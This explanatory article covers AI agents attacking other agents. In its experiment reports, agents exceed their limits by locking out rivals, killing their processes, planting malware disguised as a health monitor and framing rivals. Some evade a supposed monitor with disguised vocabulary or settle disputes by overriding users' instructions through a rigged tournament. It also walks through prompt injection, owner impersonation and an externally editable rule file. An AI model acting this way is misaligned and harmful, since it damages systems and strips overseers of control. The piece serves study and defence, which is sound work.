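# AI agents that attack other AI agents: hijacking, logic bombs and data theft

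## What an AI agent is made of and how another agent can attack it

An AI agent is a language model run in a software loop that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A language model on its own only produces text. In an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the model can write a holiday travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. In an agent-on-agent attack, one AI agent compromises another, either by its own choice or on someone's orders. The subject is new because agents only recently got standard ways to connect to the outside world and to each other. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which agents use to hand each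 other work.

### The parts an attacker can reach

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is an example of an AI agent. When a programmer asks it to repair a failing test, the software around the model adds the request to some standing text and sends everything to the model. The reply may contain a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the software treats as an instruction to open a file or run a command. The software carries out the instruction, appends the result to the existing text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the test passes. The agent may also write itself a note for the next session.

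The model itself is the hardest part of an agent for an outsider to change, because the attacker would have to tamper with its training or replace the stored numbers that make it up. Most attacks on agents instead change what the model reads.

An agent reads some of this text again in every session. An instruction file is a text file that tells the agent how to behave, and the software loads it into the agent's context (the text the model has in front of it). Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has several, including one called SOUL.md. Persistent memory is notes that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes both instruction files and memory as "context, not enforced configuration". The model usually follows them, but nothing forces it to, and if two instructions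 conflict, it may follow either. So neither a malicious line in such a file nor the owner's line forbidding the same thing is guaranteed to work.

Programmers usually share a project's instruction file through version control, the system that tracks and combines a team's code changes. Anyone who gets a change to that file accepted can therefore give instructions to the whole team's agents. Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for approval before a project's instruction file can import text from outside the working directory, to guard against files that other people have committed.

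A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that gives an agent a new ability. Claude Code loads a skill when the user invokes it or when the model selects it as relevant. Tools are functions that the software runs when the model calls them, such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. An attacker can supply a malicious skill, or corrupt what a legitimate tool returns without altering the tool.

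All of this runs on ordinary program code: the loop, its settings and the scripts it runs. Hard limits belong in this code. For example, Claude Code lets an owner install a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can block it regardless of the model's output. This protection lasts as long as neither the agent nor whoever controls it can edit the hook.

An agent also has credentials, which are the passwords, access tokens and API keys that prove it may use a system. They are often stored in configuration files or environment variables, where any command the agent runs can read them. The model usually runs on someone else's computers, so the agent sends text to a service over a network and acts on the replies. Whoever controls that service can read what the agent sends and write the replies.

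### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

The model receives all its text as one long sequence, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a likely continuation. The sequence can include the owner's rules, last week's notes, the programmer's request and a file that a stranger wrote. Developers put markers between these sources, and the model learns in training to give some sources more weight, but no mechanism enforces that weighting. A sentence in the stranger's file can therefore lead the model to write a tool call, and if it does, the software executes the call like any other.

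Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it. The applicant never uses the system directly, so security people call this indirect prompt injection. This form matters most for agents because their work involves reading other people's text.

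David C compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data; inside it, he writes, there is only ever "next token". He concludes that prompt injection may never have a comparable cure. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the same point using computer memory, which an operating system can divide into areas for data and areas for executable instructions. It finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models.

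Current models turn instructions and data into points in the same numerical space. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented as long as nothing outside that space enforces a separation between the two. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't show how often attacks work in practice.

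Researchers usually measure attacks by their success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal is reached. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in which researchers retrained small models on a varied set of attacks. Stock attacks then succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts, on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their text, for around 250 tries, still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The team had chosen these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to everyday risk. It is still the more relevant figure when the attacker is an agent, because an agent can easily produce 250 rewrites.

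Two other defences reduce the risk but don't remove it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026. One is training a model to rank trusted instructions above the rest, and the other is marking untrusted text with special tokens.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating data from instructions is the right goal. Memory, skills and messages from third parties contain instructions by design, so a defence that stripped them out would break the agent. Some attacks also contain no instruction at all. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether it is an attack depends on whether that claim is true, which the agent often cannot check. They tested two commercial-grade injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails they had written.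 The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The emails avoided the stock phrases that such detectors learn to catch, so the result shows more about which attacks the detectors cover than about how well they detect those. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that false data can do harm even when an agent follows no outside instruction, for instance by ending up as an argument in a tool call.

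The damage a successful injection can do depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a consultation by the US standards institute NIST, describes "policy-level remote code execution". The attacker gets code to run on the victim's machine by steering the agent's decisions, without finding a flaw in any program.

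### Control, logic bombs and stolen data

An attacker hijacks an agent by making it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The attacker can do this through any text the agent reads, or by controlling the service that supplies the model. A hijack through a web page may end with the session. But if the attacker also adds a line to an instruction file, a skill or the persistent memory, the software will load it again, possibly for months, and the owner may think the agent or a colleague wrote it.

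A logic bomb is hidden code or hidden instructions that do harm only when a set condition is met. The textbook case is a programmer who plants code that deletes company files if his employer fires him. The dormant code or instructions are the implant, the condition that activates them is the trigger, and the harmful action is the payload. In an agent, the implant may be program code or a sentence in a notes file. Conditional instructions also have ordinary uses. Claude Code, for example, lets owners write rules that load only when the agent works on matching files. This saves space, but it also means that inspecting one session's context will not show every instruction the agent might later receive.

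*The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three conditions for data theft: a secret in the agent's working context, untrusted text that the agent can read, and tools that act on the outside world. A coding assistant that holds an access token and browses the web meets all three. In the preprint's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to leak a secret when asked plainly, but leaked it every time when the most effective wordings presented the leak as a routine technical requirement. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the gap appeared in five of the six models tested. A stolen credential is more useful to an attacker than most stolen data because it works without the agent until someone revokes it. It may also give the attacker access to the repository that holds the agent's instruction files, and so a way to control the agent.

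Two more terms describe how an attack spreads. A worm copies itself from one victim to the next. A supply-chain compromise reaches its victims through software or components that they trust and install. For an agent, those components include skills, shared instruction files and program libraries. Either kind of attack can deliver a logic bomb, steal credentials or hijack its victim.

### Where the attacking agent comes from

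Agents that work together have many ways to attack each other. Nguyen and colleagues point to the authority over tools that agents delegate to one another, the memory they share and the messages they exchange. They list 193 threats in nine categories, but the list began as generative AI output that an expert then reviewed, so it describes possible attacks more than ones that have happened. Agents that don't work together can still come into contact through a shared machine, a public code repository or a web page that one writes and the other reads.

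A person may instruct an agent to attack another. This kind of attack has the most laboratory evidence because researchers can give the instruction and count the results. Financial Express' *Can AI hack AI?* reports a study in *Nature Communications* in which researchers told four reasoning models to attack nine other models in conversation, with an overall success rate of 97.14%. The attacks were jailbreaks, in which the attacker persuades a model to break its own safety rules. A jailbroken chatbot is less useful to an attacker than a hijacked agent with tools and credentials. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from investigations of live incidents and from honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to attract and record attackers. This evidence shows what the software did but seldom what its operator typed, so investigators often have to guess how much of the attack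 the agent devised itself.

An agent may also attack because someone has hijacked it, in which case its owner is a victim too. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, use the term "prompt infection" for malicious instructions that reach an agent from inside the system, for example from another agent. According to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026), the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found weaknesses of this sort in systems at JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies. One agent takes in a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts the first. Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, cited in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), considers it a form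 of prompt injection. The mechanism is largely the same, but the instruction comes from another agent, which makes the victim more likely to follow it.

Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, found a similar weakness in a Google code repository, where an agent open to the public could trigger a more powerful one reserved for maintainers. He tested the hand-off in a replica, and Google has since hardened the repository. His employer, the security vendor Pillar Security, calls this the first practical case in a production system, but only the company's own word supports that claim. Most of the evidence for hijacked go-betweens comes from researchers' demonstrations on or around real systems, which show a possible route for theft rather than an actual theft.

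Finally, an agent may attack another agent because it is in the way, without any malicious person or injected text being involved. The evidence for this kind of attack is the narrowest. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave several copies of a Claude model incompatible tasks on one shared machine, and the copies sabotaged each other. This was a staged test of one developer's models. Anthropic mentions that behaviour in real deployment inspired the test, but does not describe that behaviour or say how common it is.

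## Claude agents that sabotaged each other over a shared codebase

On 13 August 2026, Anthropic published its experiment on agents with incompatible tasks. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangerous things the company's models can do, carried out the work. Nobody had told the agents to sabotage each other, and in many runs they later stopped, removed their malware and apologised.

### Three agents and one backend

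In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one). A fourth virtual machine held the backend of an application, the part that runs on a server, written in Python. The three agents each had to rewrite this backend in a different programming language without changing what it did. In the runs Anthropic quotes from, the languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript. At the start, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model. They tested at least five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

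Each of the three agents ran on its own machine, and the backend they fought over was on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Two press accounts differ on whether the agents shared a machine because each describes only part of this setup. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026) describes separate virtual machines, while Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the agents had access to the same computer system.

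When one agent killed a rival's process or locked its account, the damage was on the fourth machine. Anthropic describes no case in which an agent got into a rival's own machine and changed its instruction files, its memory or the model behind it. The agents therefore sabotaged each other's work and access but did not hijack each other. The victim's own software kept running throughout, so the victim could retaliate.

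### From undone work to disguised malware

Every model that Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* calls the agents paranoid, but others really were blocking their work. The agents were mistaken about the reason, since the others were also just carrying out their instructions.

According to The Space Lab, the conflict began with agents reverting each other's work. Anthropic doesn't mention this step, but it is plausible, because three agents each deploying their own version to one machine have to replace each other's. In one run, Mythos Preview referred in its reasoning to an "infinite deploy war" that could make the live system unusable. The Space Lab is also the source for the rest of the usual sequence, in which agents locked accounts, then killed processes, then planted code.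 Anthropic lists the same acts and adds that the malware grew more aggressive, but it doesn't say when each act occurred, and individual runs may have gone in a different order.

The agents disabled each other's accounts with ordinary system administration tools. On a Unix machine, an account called root can do anything, and a command called sudo lets selected users act with root's powers. Some agents removed rivals from the group allowed to use sudo. Others locked a rival's account or blocked SSH, the usual way to log in to such a machine over a network. Mythos Preview, which had root in one run, considered taking these rights away from the other two users. In its reasoning, the model called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues" and then weighed that against the prospect of an endless fight. The words "real colleagues" suggest that it had not ruled out that people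 were behind the other accounts.

Agents also wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rivals' processes and killed them. Such a script runs without further input from the model, so the agent can return to its migration while every restart by the rival fails within moments.

The agents then turned to disguise. Rivals could stop a kill script by searching for its name, so Opus 4.8 planned to give its script a new random name each time, built on a harmless-looking word. A comment in the script reads "pretend to be a system health monitor". Opus 4.6, which was working on the Rust version, planned to get past the TypeScript agent's watchdog, a small program that checks whether the right backend is running. Its Rust backend would identify itself as the TypeScript one whenever queried, so that the watchdog would leave it alone. Some agents went further and deployed malicious code that looked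 as if it belonged to another agent. With three parties in the dispute, such code could set the other two against each other, and an engineer who investigated afterwards might well blame the wrong one.

Anthropic also calls the malware "self-replicating" but doesn't explain how it copied itself or where the copies went. The copies may just have been backups on the shared machine, in case the original was deleted. Anthropic doesn't describe the code spreading from one victim to another, as a worm would.

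### Which of these were logic bombs

Most of the sabotage does not fit the definition of a logic bomb. Reverting a rival's work and locking its account take effect at once and leave nothing hidden that waits for a trigger. Opus 4.6's false identification was a deception, but it would only have kept a backend alive.

The kill script comes closest to a logic bomb. It acts when a rival's process appears, so it has both a trigger and a payload. A script that runs openly under an honest name doesn't qualify, because a logic bomb has to be hidden. Opus 4.8's version posed as a system monitor, so it meets every part of the definition. It still differs from the typical logic bomb, which a disgruntled programmer leaves dormant for months in a company that doesn't know it has an enemy. The kill script was active the whole time, and its trigger was something the rival was bound to do again soon.

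The code planted in a rival's name was hidden, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it acted immediately or waited for a trigger, so it may or may not have been a logic bomb. Self-replication isn't evidence either way, since code can copy itself with or without a trigger.

A test with no rival agent is a closer match for the structure of a logic bomb. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, describes a run in which Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files its task required. The agent added a few lines to a start-up file that a more privileged user might run later. If that happened, the lines would give the agent access to the files and then delete themselves. But the agent labelled the lines with comments and told the user about them in its final message, so they were not secret. They were also arguably harmless, because they only opened up the task's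 own folder. Anthropic's monitoring found self-deleting workarounds in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's replies.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs reached none of these endings within the four hours.

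Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the group, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended, which makes it less reassuring. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, a lockout had already ended the fight when the agents reversed it and agreed on a truce. On a company's live system, the lockout would have done damage before the truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

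The truces followed a rough pattern. An agent concluded in its reasoning that the others were acting on conflicting instructions, not out of hostility. The agents then wrote to each other in the project's text files and commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each code change. They explained what they had been told to do, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Many of the notes included apologies. Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). This is weak evidence about what goes on inside the model, but the admission was useful because it let the other agents know what to look for.

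Asking a human was the right way to resolve the conflict, because only the people who gave the instructions could decide which language the backend should use. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead settled the question themselves. They proposed a tournament, measured how well the application performed in each language and gave the winner the codebase. The Rust agent had worked out beforehand that Rust would probably win. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would favour Rust. In its reasoning, it also warned against being seen to choose a metric to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted their loss gracefully.

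Anthropic counts this as a truce, and it is better than malware. But two of the three agents had dropped their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had seen. A user who had asked for a Go backend would have received a Rust one because a Rust agent proposed the contest. Anthropic worries that the independence that lets agents resolve such disputes also makes them harder for people to oversee and correct.

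### What the fighting depended on

The researchers built the conflict into the instructions. One backend could not end up in three languages, so any agent that kept going was bound to collide with the others. The finding is therefore how the agents responded to the collision, not that it happened. They had administrator powers and could have stopped to ask about a job they could not finish, but every model tested went through a period of sabotage first.

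Anthropic suspects that the models differ mainly in how consistently they consider others' goals, and it attributes the worst spirals, in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a failure to do so. Another of its experiments fits this explanation. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts favoring the better option were split among the agents, so they could choose correctly only by sharing what they knew and taking each other's information seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. This evidence is only suggestive, because sharing facts with a partner is very different from making peace with a rival, and a more capable model may do better at both for unrelated reasons.

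LobsterBlog's *The Help Was the Harm* draws the bleaker lesson from the experiment that an agent's usefulness and its danger come from the same ability. The lockouts by Mythos-class agents partly support this, but ability alone can't explain why Mythos 5 had the best endings rather than the worst. Ability seems to have made the agents quicker at both sabotage and negotiation, and something else determined which of the two they ended with.

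Sharing a codebase doesn't by itself set Claude agents against each other. In a separate test, Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents a shared goal, to build a computer game over 12 hours using a common code repository and a message forum. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly here too. In the 80-agent runs, they opened 876 and 980 proposed changes respectively but completed few of them, because the proposals clashed and the agents abandoned them. Anthropic reports no sabotage, however. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes a more successful project. Working on one codebase, 16 agents used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions to write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

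Competition for scarce resources doesn't always lead to targeted attacks either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that couldn't coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each sent up to 30 requests a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. The effect resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a system so that others can't use it, but no agent was targeting another.

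These comparisons suggest that incompatible goals and ignorance of the other agents were major causes of the turf war, but they can't prove it, because the experiments differ in several ways at once. Anthropic reports no version of the turf war in which the agents knew about each other from the start, had a forum, or lacked administrator powers, so it is unclear which of these conditions mattered most.

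The experiment is also limited by its use of identical copies. Anthropic found elsewhere that copies of one model make strikingly similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Three identical agents may therefore escalate together, because each responds to moves it would have made itself. They may also make peace more easily, because a truce that one finds reasonable will probably seem reasonable to the other two. The 98% figure covers only how Mythos 5 behaves with copies of itself, not how it would fare against another developer's agent or one that an attacker controls. A dishonest opponent could find it easy to exploit an agent that readily stands down and explains itself.

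### Turf wars outside the experiment

Something very similar had already happened by accident, which is the best reason to think this behaviour is more than an artefact of the test. In June 2026, two months before the experiment appeared, Anthropic reported in its system card that it had detected a "multiagent turf war" while monitoring internal use. Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a fault in the surrounding software started some of them in the same working folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many killed the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They gave processes false names, launched decoys and left scripts running in the background to kill duplicates.

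These tactics are nearly the same as those in the August experiment, even though nobody had given these agents incompatible goals and they were only in each other's way. The resemblance makes this incident the most likely candidate for the real-world behaviour that inspired the experiment, though Anthropic doesn't identify it as such.

During the conflict over shared resources, some agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning and killing their processes when certain words came up. To evade this supposed oversight, they began to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Although the filter did not exist, this is more troubling than anything in the staged version, because a developer who relies on reading an agent's reasoning would want it to stay in plain language whatever the agent believes about who is reading.

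It is hard to tell from this incident how common such turf wars are. Anthropic calls them very rare and found only one, though it involved many agents. Its figures come from an automated search of its own internal traffic, where most agents presumably work alone or with partners they know about. Agents are more likely to interfere with each other at a company that runs many independent ones on the same servers. Anthropic also states that the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, so it evidently doesn't count the turf war as one. That is defensible if malice requires a wish to do harm, but the distinction matters little to someone whose process was killed by an agent that then hid the evidence.

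Agents also do harm in pursuit of an assigned task even without a rival. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it found a recurring problem of recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried it most, Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, where most Python programmers download their software libraries. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

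That second fault makes it harder to infer from a test how agents would behave in real life. If the agents in the turf war suspected a test, they might have behaved better than usual to make a good impression, or sabotaged more freely because they assumed no real system was at stake. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. When Anthropic steered the model to suspect this less in other evaluations, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic reports no such check for the turf war.

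Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects the problem to grow. Developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and he argues that training them harder this way may make them so eager that small mistakes set off surprising conflicts, even where everyone is supposed to cooperate. Some evidence suggests that training can make agents hostile to one another. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson says that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

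Making agents more cooperative may not prevent attacks that nobody ordered, because some have come from agents that cooperated too well. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They coordinated through a message board hidden in file names, and one agent reasoned that it could carry on because its peers were doing the same. Unlike in an ordinary deployment, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, just as nobody had told Anthropic's agents to attack each other. Anderson concludes that developers have to train against conflict and collusion at once, and that an agent that defers more readily to its peers may be less likely to fight them but more likely to join them in something worse.

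A simpler remedy, which doesn't depend on the model's character, is for the server's owner to give each agent its own account and working folder, without root access unless the job needs it. Unix normally stops one user from killing another user's processes or locking another user's account. The lockouts in the experiment required root access, which a migration job can often do without. Agents that share an account don't have this protection from each other, as the accident with the maths problems showed.

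## Rewriting an agent's memory and identity files: the Agents of Chaos study

The Claude agents in the turf war fought over a server but left each other's instruction files and memory alone. Changing those files can do more lasting damage, because the agent reads them again in later sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents. One researcher got an agent to wipe its own identity files. Another persuaded the same agent to adopt rules that an outsider could rewrite at any time. Under those rules, the agent tried to get a second agent to shut down.

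### Six agents on two chat servers

All six agents ran on OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage that persisted between sessions. It could run any program through a shell, or command line. Some agents also had administrator privileges. The agents sent email through ProtonMail and talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira shared one Discord server, and the other four shared another.

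Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its machine. Chris Wendler owned Ash, an agent that appears in eight of the report's 16 cases. The attackers were volunteers from the lab and its collaborators. They had no authority over the agents they attacked, but they could message them as freely as the owners could.

OpenClaw advises against this arrangement in its security recommendations. In a revised version of the report, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw agents are not meant to serve several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to the agents' chat channels. The researchers had also lifted the default limits on tools. A careful owner would face less risk than Wendler did, though any agent that answers email from strangers is similarly exposed.

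### What OpenClaw's files do

OpenClaw stores an agent's character, instructions and memory as plain text files in one folder. Each message or scheduled check-in starts a new turn, and the software loads most of these files into the model's context.

| File | What it contains | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities and how to use memory | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and limits on behaviour | Every turn |
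| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and description of itself | Every turn |
| USER.md | The owner's name, time zone and personal notes | Every turn |
| TOOLS.md | Advice on using local tools, with no power to block them | Every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for the scheduled check-in | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions | Private sessions only |
| Daily logs | Running notes on each day's events | When the agent opens them |

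OpenClaw's scheduled check-in, called a heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to work through HEARTBEAT.md. The agent's values, loosely what it should care about and refuse to do, come partly from the model's training and partly from files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. The model also receives the owner's identity as text, and has no built-in way to check whether the person writing to it is that owner.

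The model behind an OpenClaw agent doesn't learn from its conversations, so anything the agent retains between sessions has to be in its files. The agent can edit all of them, including its own operating rules. Three of the six agents made 707 edits to their text files in 22 days, according to Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026). Editable files help an owner correct an agent's habits, but an agent that edits them whenever someone asks can also do so for an attacker.

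After such an edit, the next session starts from the new text, and the model has no older version to compare it with. An attacker can also empty SOUL.md instead of rewriting it, and the model will no longer read it because OpenClaw skips blank files. A stranger's suggestion could also reach the memory indirectly, because OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compressing a long conversation.

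The change lasts until someone restores the files. An owner can prevent the change by making the folder read-only, but then the agent can't save new memories there.

### Posing as the owner

On 10 February, a researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Wendler. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Ash noticed that the new name did not match the account's permanent Discord ID.

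The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded. It accepted the researcher as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages. When asked, it began preparing a system shutdown. It also wiped the files that held its memory, character, tool settings and records of the people it had dealt with. It took a new name and accepted new instructions about who had administrative access.

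Shapira and colleagues describe the files as deleted in one place, modified in another, and overwritten in their label for the session log. Ash lost its old instructions in all three accounts, but the difference matters more to the owner, because Ash saved the changes through version control, which normally keeps the earlier text.

"Agents of Chaos" calls the result "a full compromise of the agent's identity and governance structure". That fairly describes what happened to the files, but Wendler still controlled the machine. The published logs include a recovery session, and by the next day another researcher was testing Ash again.

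Ash's willingness to erase its memory seems to have depended heavily on who it thought was asking. A few days earlier, Alex Loftus, one of six researchers Ash had named in a public post without their consent, had demanded ever larger amends. Ash removed the researchers' details from MEMORY.md and its daily logs but refused to delete the whole memory file, even when another agent argued that losing its memory was not the same as dying. Yet it later wiped that file and the rest for someone it took to be Wendler.

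Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions. This would probably have helped, since Ash had already used the ID to spot the impostor once. But the agent may ignore or overwrite its instructions. If OpenClaw's code checked the sender's ID before allowing any change to the files, an impostor would find it harder to bypass the check by persuading the agent.

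The impersonation still worked nine days later. Natalie Shapira, posing as Wendler, told Ash about an invented emergency involving a dangerous man and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the story on Moltbook, a public network for AI agents, but its account there was already suspended. Within minutes, several researchers wrote to Shapira about the message. "Agents of Chaos" does not mention any agent acting on it.

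### A constitution that an outsider could edit

On 11 February, Negev Taglicht attacked Ash without needing a false identity. Taglicht proposed that the two of them write a constitution, a set of rules for how Ash should run its Discord server. They kept it in a GitHub Gist, a text file on GitHub's website that Taglicht could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. Taglicht could then change the rules without touching Ash's machine. If Wendler had inspected the memory file, he would have seen the same link before and after each change. It would have been safer for Ash to save a copy of the text, because Taglicht couldn't have altered it from outside.

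Taglicht then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own rules of conduct. On one, Ash had to address different users in different styles, such as pirate slang. On another, it could send professional emails on request without asking permission. On the "Agents' Security Test Day", it had to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Shapira and colleagues think this format raised less suspicion than explicit rules would have.

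A holiday resembles a logic bomb in that it is a dormant instruction with a condition attached, but the date alone did not trigger it. Taglicht, the attacker, had to message Ash that day and tell it to read the constitution and act on it.

In the first version of the report, Shapira and colleagues wrote that Ash "readily complied". In the revised version, they wrote that Ash refused about half the time. Taglicht then reworded the instructions in the constitution, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

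After a person hijacked Ash, it tried to get another agent, Flux, to shut down. On the Security Test Day, Ash sent six manipulative emails to Flux, which ran on the same model. Shapira and colleagues describe this only as an attempt and don't report that Flux shut down.

When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash shared it. It sent Jarvis the link and explained the rules, although neither Taglicht's messages nor the constitution had told it to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash had extended the attacker's control to a second agent, but this goes further than their evidence, because they don't report that Jarvis saved the link or followed the rules. If Jarvis had saved the link and kept consulting it, Taglicht could have redirected both agents with a single edit.

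Taglicht added a table of banned members and their alleged offences, such as violence, to the constitution and asked Ash to enforce the bans. Ash removed members from the server, including Shapira.

On the study's website, Shapira (2026) argues that no improvement in the model will stop an agent from trusting a document at an address that a user controls. Ash's refusals count against the strongest form of this claim, because they show that a model can reject the contents of such a document. But the text alone doesn't show who last edited it, so a harmless-looking change could still get past a much better model.

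### When agents refused or warned each other

The day before it adopted the constitution, Ash had refused to spread an attack. P Sam Sahil asked it to post a fake system update on Moltbook containing encoded instructions for any agent that read it. The instructions would have made those agents send identifying details to an outside email address and spread a false story about data loss. Ash decoded the instructions, identified them as an attempt to steal data and refused to post the update. It refused again when Sahil put the instructions in an image, and turned down more than 14 requests that used fake marks of authority.

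A day later, the same agent readily sent Jarvis the constitution without being told to, most likely because it looked like a shared project that Ash had helped to write, whereas Sahil's update had looked like an attack. An agent that recognises familiar attacks may still pass on a harmful document that arrived through ordinary cooperation.

The best example of one agent protecting another involved Doug and Mira. Shapira had separately asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Their owner, Andy, later reminded them to check their email, and they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. When Doug saw what Mira had done, it warned that Shapira was making the same requests of both of them to learn how their systems were laid out. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests from Shapira.

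But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have lost it by the next session. Taglicht's constitution was more likely to last than Doug's warning because Ash had saved a link to the constitution.

Doug and Mira also resisted an impersonation. Gabriele Sarti emailed them as Andy, claiming that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him, then checked by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was really Andy. Someone who had stolen the account would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as reassurance, although both relied on the same account.

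These successes don't show that Claude is safer than Kimi K2.5. The researchers didn't run the same attacks on both models, and Doug and Mira carried out most of the other requests that outsiders made, including commands on their owner's machines.

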